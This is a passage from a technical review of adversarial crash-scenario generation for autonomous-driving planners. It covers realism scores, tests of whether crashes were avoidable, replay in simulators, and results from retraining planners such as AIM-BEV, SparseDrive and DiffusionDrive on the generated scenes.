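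Their realism scores show that some measures provide very little information. Each score compares the distribution of a quantity in the adversary's motion with its distribution in the recorded motion, and a lower score means a closer match.

| Scenarios | Heading score | Acceleration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified recordings | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| CAT | 0.136 | 0.291 |
| CAT with RCG | 0.135 | 0.281 |
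| SEAL | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 0.135 | 0.117 |

The acceleration score can distinguish an attack from ordinary driving, but the heading score can't. RCG improved the acceleration score noticeably for SEAL but hardly for CAT. Stoler and colleagues call these scores a rough proxy that misses important aspects of the interaction.

They also do not penalize adversaries that leave the road, because road users in real crashes often do. KING rejects every scenario in which an adversarial agent leaves the road, so it probably discards some realistic crashes along with the unrealistic ones.

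Yin and colleagues warn that diffusion models that generate controls may produce the same swerves as KING, though they didn't test this. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* should avoid the problem because it applies guidance to positions and computes the headings afterward, so the gradient can move each position directly toward the ego vehicle.

### Could the ego vehicle have escaped?

An unavoidable crash reveals no mistake by the planner and offers no correct response to learn. KING tests whether a crash is avoidable by replacing the planner with the same kind of rule-based driver that controls the starting traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues call this driver the expert, and they consider a scenario solvable if the expert gets through it safely.

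They applied this test to KING's collisions with AIM-BEV and to those from the simpler method that shifts one agent shortly before its closest approach. All results are for four agents and 80 starting scenarios. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Share of these that the expert solves | Solvable collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KING | 63 | 76.25% | 48 |
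| Shift of up to 1 m, 1 s earlier | 34 | 64.71% | 22 |
| Shift of up to 1 m, 2 s earlier | 35 | 65.72% | 23 |
| Shift of up to 2 m, 1 s earlier | 49 | 53.06% | 26 |
| Shift of up to 2 m, 2 s earlier | 44 | 47.73% | 21 |

KING produced about twice as many solvable collisions as the best of the random shifts. Its higher share of solvable collisions may come partly from longer warning, because KING can move an agent gradually over 20 seconds, while a sudden shift leaves only a second or two to respond.

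Hanselmann and colleagues grouped the solvable collisions of AIM-BEV and TransFuser into six types with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar cases together.

| Type of collision | Example with AIM-BEV |
| --- | --- |
| Cut-in, or the ego vehicle hits a car from behind | Hits a slow car during a turn |
| Head-on | Drives overconfidently through a junction without signals |
| Merge | Fails to merge safely in a roundabout, partly because it can't see behind |
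| Side collision with oncoming traffic | Leaves too little room while turning |
| Ego vehicle hits the side of a crossing car | Fails to brake for a car that doesn't yield |
| Crossing car hits the side of the ego vehicle | Misjudges whether it is safe to continue |

The first two types were the most common for both planners, but all six occurred fairly often. This is good evidence that the search doesn't keep finding the same kind of scenario, although the clustering would have produced six groups however similar the scenarios were.

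#### The limits of one expert

A scenario the expert fails to solve may still be avoidable. The expert responds to a predicted collision only by braking, so it can't swerve around an obstacle or speed up to clear a junction. It also collided in 3.66% of drives on the 82 junction routes with dense traffic in CARLA.

The expert can also make a scenario look easier than it is. It receives the exact position of every car within 30 m, including cars hidden from the planner. It also receives their current steering and throttle, and predicts their paths by assuming that these stay the same. A human driver or a camera-based planner can detect a turn only once the car has begun to move differently.

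When the other agents are fixed, an expert can also pass the test without responding to any danger. A planner driving at 5 m/s reaches a junction 20 m away after four seconds. An expert driving at 4 m/s arrives a second later, when the attacker may already have gone. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that a different driving style can solve some scenarios, and found that retraining AIM-BEV on ordinary traffic alone prevented 43% of the crashes in a held-out set.

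A stricter test would let the planner drive until two seconds before the crash, then have the expert take over at the same position and speed. This would measure whether the crash could still be avoided once the danger had developed.

#### Solving for an escape directly

To test whether a scenario is avoidable, Seyam and colleagues keep the attacker's path fixed and search for an ego path with as much clearance as possible, instead of using a driver. The path must stay on the road, avoid all other vehicles, obey the limits of a car's motion and lead toward the goal. The search uses MAP-Elites, the same grid method that produced the attacks. One axis of the grid runs from braking to accelerating and the other from left to right, so the search covers escapes that KING's expert would never try.

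The solver rejects a scene if no path clears the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. This removed 15% of the attacks. The remaining scenes often had several escapes, including braking, swerving, holding speed and accelerating past the attacker.

A clearance of 4 m is strict if it applies for the rest of the drive. Two cars side by side in lanes 3.7 m wide have centers 3.7 m apart and a gap of about 1.9 m between their sides, so an escape into the next lane would fail whether the solver measures clearance between centers or between sides. Some of the rejected attacks were probably avoidable with a smaller clearance.

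On the other hand, the solver plans with the attacker's entire future path, which no driver would know. The paper also doesn't specify when the one-second delay begins. If it begins with the scene, and the attacker only starts to cut in after three seconds, the solver has two seconds to prepare for a maneuver that nobody could have predicted.

Testing with a single reaction delay shows only whether a collision is avoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it stops 8.3 m after it starts braking. It can avoid an obstacle that appears 20 m ahead if it reacts within 1.17 seconds, or 15 m ahead if it reacts within 0.67 seconds. Reporting the longest delay that still allows an escape would separate the easy scenarios from the nearly impossible ones.

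#### Avoidability and fault

Some methods try to ensure during the search that crashes are avoidable. ReGentS excludes most attackers that start behind the ego vehicle. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* reports that a cost function based on time to collision can make the adversary aim at the ego vehicle's current position, which causes abrupt crashes that leave the ego vehicle little chance to react. The paper instead compares the adversary's position at one step with the ego vehicle's position a few steps later, so the adversary heads for a point further along the ego vehicle's path.

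The attack version of Nexus-Ω instead targets collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault. The attacker tries to reduce the room the ego vehicle needs, but only within the area where the ego vehicle is responsible for avoiding a collision. Li and colleagues then split the collisions by fault. Of the three ego drivers they tested, one replays the vehicle's recorded path and another keeps a constant velocity.

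| Ego vehicle | Scenes | Collisions, ego at fault | Collisions, ego not at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replays its recorded path | Recorded | 0.02% | 0.97% |
| Replays its recorded path | Nexus-Ω attack | 19.50% | 4.47% |
| Keeps a constant velocity | Recorded | 8.00% | 10.35% |
| Keeps a constant velocity | Nexus-Ω attack | 17.25% | 6.34% |

The attack clearly shifts collisions toward those in which the ego vehicle is at fault. But neither of these drivers reacts to traffic, so the figures reflect what the attacker aims for more than a planner's weaknesses. A human drove the recorded path safely, and following it became a fault only after the attacker moved into it.

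Whether the ego vehicle is at fault is also a separate question from whether it could have avoided the crash, so a generated set needs labels for both. The ego vehicle may be at fault for hitting a car from behind even if that car cut in and braked with too little room for anyone to stop. If another driver runs a red light, the ego vehicle is not at fault, but it may have had plenty of time to brake.

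### Does the crash recur in the full simulator?

Hanselmann and colleagues do not report replaying KING's collisions with CARLA's own vehicle physics. For AIM-BEV, both the attack and the expert's solution run entirely in the proxy simulation. For TransFuser, CARLA only renders the sensor data, and the bicycle model still moves the cars. The share of KING's crashes that would recur under CARLA's physics is therefore unknown. The evidence from CARLA is indirect, namely that AIM-BEV collided less often there after retraining on KING's scenarios.

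Some crashes will probably disappear in CARLA, because the proxy doesn't model traffic lights and AIM-BEV's red-light input is always off during the attack. Two cars that meet in a junction in the proxy might never meet in CARLA, because one of them would be waiting at a red light.

The other reason is that KING and ReGentS stop searching as soon as the bounding boxes overlap. Many of the collisions they find may be slight, and small differences in motion could turn them into near misses. Continuing the search until small changes no longer prevent the crash would help. For example, a developer could rerun each scenario 20 times with starting positions shifted by up to 20 cm and report how many runs still end in a crash.

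There are two ways to replay a scenario in CARLA. Sending CARLA the attacker's optimized steering and throttle tests whether the maneuver works under its physics, but small errors build up over 20 seconds. Moving the attacker along its optimized path preserves the maneuver, so it tests only whether the ego vehicle still crashes. If a crash doesn't recur, running both replays would show whether the attacker's motion or the ego vehicle's caused the difference.

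ReGentS's collisions recur in Waymax by construction, because the search itself runs there, but this doesn't test whether they would survive more realistic physics.

Seyam and colleagues do report a recurrence rate: their real planners hit the attacker in 64% and 52% of the rendered scenes. With 50 scenes per planner, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The test also appears to be open loop. Each scene is a fixed video from cameras moving along the escape path, so the planner's driving doesn't change what the cameras show. Their closed-loop tests use scenarios from NeuroNCAP instead of the generated attacks.

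Even a few tests on hardware, like the RADIUM trials with a one-tenth-scale car, can reveal errors that two similar simulators share.

### What to report with a generated set

A developer who receives a set of adversarial scenarios can judge it much better if it comes with the following information:

- the limits on steering, acceleration, jerk and tire grip, and the share of crashes that remain with a smaller time step
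- the result of each realism test, next to the result of the same test on real recordings
- the share of crashes that remain when the other agents return to their original motion, and when the attacker can react
- the avoidability test, including what the escaping driver knows, when it takes over, which maneuvers it can use and how many scenarios it rejects
- the number of collisions of each type, with fault recorded separately from avoidability
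- the share of crashes that recur with the real planner in a closed-loop run of the full simulator, with traffic lights on, and the share that survive small shifts in the starting positions

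## Retraining planners on the generated scenarios

Developers can add the scenarios that pass the checks to a planner's training data and continue its training, which researchers call fine-tuning.

### From a crash to a training example

KING and the surrogate method follow the same procedure:

1. Attack the planner in many starting scenarios.
2. Discard the crashes that the ego vehicle could not have avoided.
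3. Label each remaining scenario with a safe ego trajectory.
4. Mix these examples with ordinary driving data.
5. Fine-tune the planner on the mixture.
6. Test it on scenarios that the generator did not make, and on ordinary driving.

The filter also keeps planners that learn by trial and error from becoming too cautious. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that unavoidable crashes make them drive too cautiously, since nothing they try improves the outcome.

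Hanselmann and colleagues get their labels from the rule-based expert, and Seyam and colleagues get theirs from their escape solver. In both cases the planner's inputs also come from the safe drive, so the training data includes the views of a driver who reacted in time but not of one who reacted late. Hanselmann and colleagues partly make up for this by rotating half of the training samples by up to 20 degrees, which teaches the planner to recover from a wrong heading.

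The ratio of critical to ordinary samples affects how cautious the planner becomes. The expert knows the other cars' speeds, steering and throttle, but AIM-BEV sees only their positions, so two scenes can look identical to AIM-BEV and have different labels. Fine-tuning minimizes the absolute difference between AIM-BEV's path and the expert's, so the best output for identical inputs is the median label. Suppose a car waits at the edge of a junction in 1% of ordinary samples, where the expert drives on, and in 5% of critical samples, where the expert brakes. If these scenes look identical to AIM-BEV, the median label switches to braking once critical samples make up more than a sixth of the mix.

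Hanselmann and colleagues have 91,000 ordinary samples and about 8,000 critical ones. If they pooled them, the training set would contain 910 examples of driving past a waiting car and 400 of braking for one, so the planner would learn to drive on. They instead fill each training batch with 60% ordinary and 40% critical data. Braking examples then make up 2% of the batch and driving-on examples 0.6%, so the planner brakes for every waiting car, including the harmless ones.

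*World Models as Adversaries* penalizes the planner during fine-tuning for drifting from its original behavior in normal traffic. Without those penalties, the score on a random sample of ordinary scenes fell from 90.71 to 88.60, and the score on hard scenes hardly changed (80.05 with the penalties, 80.20 without).

Tests on the generator's own scenarios can miss such side effects. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies against several generators and tested each policy on scenes from more than one of them. A policy trained on scripted attacks crashed in 29.3% of scripted scenes, compared with 38.9% for a policy trained on CAT's attacks. On CAT's scenes, the rates were 34.8% and 29.8%, respectively. In the researchers' own adversarial scenes, the policy trained on scripted attacks crashed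 about as often as the one trained on their attacks, but it drove a third slower and completed half of its route on average, compared with 69% for the other policy.

### KING's retraining experiment

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV with four agents in CARLA's Town03 to Town06 and kept about 300 collisions that the expert could avoid. They held out 20% of these for testing, with no starting position of the ego vehicle appearing in both parts. They also tested on the 82 junction routes with hand-written scenarios in Town10, which was not in the training data.

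| Data for fine-tuning | Collision rate, held-out KING scenarios | Collision rate, Town10 | Route completed, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 17.48% | 93.86% | 86.74 |
| Ordinary only | 57.14% | 19.51% | 95.66% | 86.85 |
| Critical only | 28.57% | 6.10% | 91.92% | 88.37 |
| 60% ordinary, 40% critical | 28.57% | 8.13% | 94.42% | 90.20 |

The original planner crashes in 100% of these scenarios because the researchers kept only those in which it crashed. Any change to the planner can only lower this figure. The attackers also follow fixed commands, so a planner can avoid them just by changing its driving style.

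Fine-tuning on ordinary data alone shows how many crashes disappear without the critical data, so the fair estimate of what the critical data contributed is the drop in crash rate from 57.14% to 28.57%, or from about 34 crashes to 17 if the set has 60 scenarios.

The Town10 results support this interpretation. More ordinary data didn't help there, even though it includes hand-written scenarios from other towns. Mixing in critical data reduced collisions from 16 to about 7 in 82 routes. That reduction is about twice as large as a typical chance fluctuation, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Fine-tuning on critical data alone prevented slightly more collisions, but the planner completed less of its route, which lowered its driving score.

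The benefit is smaller on Longest6, a broader test with long routes through towns, countryside and highways in dense traffic. The driving score rose from 35.38 ± 1.55 to 38.84 ± 2.96, and the two ranges overlap. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that this test depends heavily on changing lanes and staying in lane over long distances, which KING's scenarios don't target.

### Fifty rendered scenes per planner

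In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues reported a similar experiment with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. For each planner, they used 50 generated scenes, rendered as video from six cameras. They repeated these scenes eight times in the training data, so the scenes made up about 13.6% of the samples. The rest were ordinary nuScenes recordings. They fine-tuned only layers in the planning head, because the planners had usually detected the other car before crashing. They ran each fine-tuning three times with different random seeds.

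The main test, NeuroNCAP, is a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and adds a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The training videos came from a different kind of renderer, a generative model, so the planners can't have succeeded just by learning that model's quirks.

Seyam and colleagues compared their targeted scenes with three alternatives, each with 50 scenes and the same fine-tuning:

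- Recovery scenes shift the ego vehicle off its path and show it how to return, with no attacker.
- Rule-based scenes contain scripted stationary and oncoming cars.
- Untargeted adversarial scenes come from the Challenger method, in which a car passes close to the recorded ego path.

The table shows the average collision rates. The open-loop test uses Challenger's own adversarial videos.

| Scenes for fine-tuning | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, closed loop | SparseDrive, open loop | DiffusionDrive, open loop |
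| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.00% | 1.67% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| Rule-based | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.91% | 0.78% |
| Untargeted adversarial | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.87% | 0.63% |
| Targeted | 12.2% | 19.2% | 0.86% | 1.02% |

Retraining on the targeted scenes roughly halved the closed-loop collision rate of both planners. DiffusionDrive's results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points compared with 0.8 for SparseDrive, but every run beat the original planner. The original DiffusionDrive had crashed in only about half of these scenes, so a planner can evidently learn from scenes in which it already avoids crashing, perhaps because they demonstrate a wider margin.

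Most of the improvement came from crossing vehicles. In these scenarios, the NeuroNCAP score (maximum 5) rose from 3.40 to 4.91 for SparseDrive and from 2.85 to 4.35 for DiffusionDrive. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest category. There, SparseDrive scored higher after retraining on rule-based or untargeted scenes (4.13 and 4.28) than on targeted ones (4.01).

#### How much the label matters

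The four kinds of scenes also differ in their labels, which partly confounds the comparison between them. The untargeted scenes, for example, use the recorded human path as their label, and that path doesn't react to the attacker. Seyam and colleagues therefore fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on the same rule-based scenes with three different labels.

| Label | Closed-loop collision rate | Open-loop collision rate |
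| --- | --- | --- |
| Path from a generative driving model | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Always brake as hard as possible | 33.1% | 1.32% |
| Solved escape | 30.8% | 1.00% |

Replacing the generative model's path with the solved escape lowered the closed-loop collision rate by 3.5 points. Replacing the scripted attackers with targeted ones, while keeping the solved escape, lowered it by another 11.6 points. So most of the targeted scenes' advantage over the rule-based ones came from the attacks.

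Always braking did nearly as well as the solved escape. The researchers attribute this to the test having a single adversary and no cross traffic, so stopping usually avoids the collision. NeuroNCAP results therefore don't show whether a planner evades skillfully or just brakes whenever something comes close.

#### Normal driving and open-loop scores

On ordinary nuScenes recordings, the collision rate stayed about the same after fine-tuning on targeted scenes (from 0.094% to 0.088% for SparseDrive and from 0.079% to 0.071% for DiffusionDrive). The average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.609 m to 0.668 m for SparseDrive and hardly changed for DiffusionDrive. This is an open-loop test, so it can't show whether the planners now stop for harmless cars or block traffic. A closed-loop test of ordinary driving, like KING's on Town10, would be more convincing.

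For DiffusionDrive, the open-loop test was misleading in both directions. Retraining on the untargeted scenes improved only the open-loop collision rate, while retraining on the targeted scenes gave the worst open-loop rate of the four retraining sets and by far the best closed-loop rate. For SparseDrive, the two rates mostly agree. Challenger's test also measures the distance to a recorded path that never reacts to the adversary, so a planner that swerves away scores worse on this measure.

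### Do the scenes have to target the same planner?

To find out whether the improvement depends on which planner the scenes target, Seyam and colleagues also fine-tuned each planner on the other's scenes.

| Scenes made against | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

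DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points when retrained on scenes generated against it, but by only 6.7 points when retrained on scenes generated against SparseDrive. The difference was much smaller for SparseDrive, which improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. For DiffusionDrive, the scenes generated against SparseDrive were no better than scripted scenes with the same kind of label, as both gave 30.8%.

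Each planner did best when fine-tuned on its own scenes. If one set of scenes had been better overall, both planners should have done best on that set. Random variation in the fine-tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because each planner scored higher in every run on its own scenes than in any run on the other's.

However, the experiment used only two planners. If targeting had no effect, both would still respond better to their own set a quarter of the time by chance. With a third planner and a third set, the probability that all three respond best to their own set by chance would fall to 1 in 27. Seyam and colleagues also appear to have used one set of scenes per planner for all three runs. Generating another 50 scenes against the same planner would show how much two sets differ when the target stays the same. The experiment also can't show why SparseDrive gained so much from DiffusionDrive's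 scenes, or how a planner with a very different design would respond.

Attacks in other work also transfer only partly. *World Models as Adversaries* trained an adversary against Plan-R1, and it lowered the scores of all seven planners tested, by 4.15 points for Plan-R1 and by 1.25 to 3.14 points for the others. A shared library of adversarial scenes is therefore probably useful for testing, but developers may gain much more from retraining on scenes generated against their own planner.

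### Attacking the retrained planner again

Neither Hanselmann and colleagues nor Seyam and colleagues report a new attack on the retrained planner. KING optimized its held-out scenarios against the planner before retraining. A new search could start from these attacks and improve them, so it would succeed in at least the 28.57% of scenarios where they still work against the retrained planner, and probably in more.

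Such an experiment would need little computing, since rerunning the attack on about 60 held-out scenarios would take at most three GPU-hours at KING's limit of three minutes per scenario. The control would be the same attack on the planner that received only ordinary data. The experiment would also test the prediction that gradients through the planner's reaction matter more once the planner is robust. For the surrogate method, the retrained planner keeps its old perception module, so the adapter that imitates this module's features may need little or no retraining. A developer could attach the new planning head to the adapter and repeat the search in about 30 GPU-hours.

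The closest gradient-based precedent is RADIUM, which attacks each newly repaired controller again, though with far fewer parameters than KING.

Recent work on repeated attacks mostly trains the attacker instead of optimizing controls. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* alternately updates a generator of adversarial paths against the current driving policy and the policy against the generator. Averaged over six training algorithms, the retrained policies still crashed in 28.9% of the generator's scenes, compared with 37.4% for policies trained on unmodified recordings. The retrained policies crashed in 15.9% of ordinary recorded scenes.

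Always training against the worst attack worked less well than sampling from the bad attacks. The researchers suggest that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the policy early in training.

Alternating between attacker and planner updates can also be unstable. *World Models as Adversaries* compared it with a single round, in which the attacker learns first and the planner then trains against a frozen copy of it. Alternating updates took 2.35 times as much computing, one of the three runs failed, and the final score on hard scenes was lower (78.30 compared with 80.05). The single-round planner lost 3.14 points under attack, while the original lost 4.15. But this attacker had learned against the original planner, so the comparison doesn't show how the retrained planner would perform against an attacker trained against it.

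### Other road users and real roads

The retraining experiments cover a narrow part of traffic. Each scene by Seyam and colleagues has one adversarial vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. KING moves up to four agents but attracts only one at a time to the ego vehicle, and its proxy simulation has no pedestrians. *World Models as Adversaries*, however, lets two vehicles attack together.

None of these experiments tested a retrained planner on a real road. The closest evidence comes from recordings of real dangerous situations, replayed in a simulator. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, policies trained against the adaptive attacker had a near miss in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on ordinary recordings.

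Measuring the effect of retraining on crash rates directly would take millions of miles of driving. Suppose the original planner has one reported crash per 530,000 miles, the rate for all traffic in the United States, and retraining halves it. A developer would need to drive each version about 13 million miles to expect about 24 crashes with the old version and 12 with the new one, a difference twice as large as a typical chance fluctuation.
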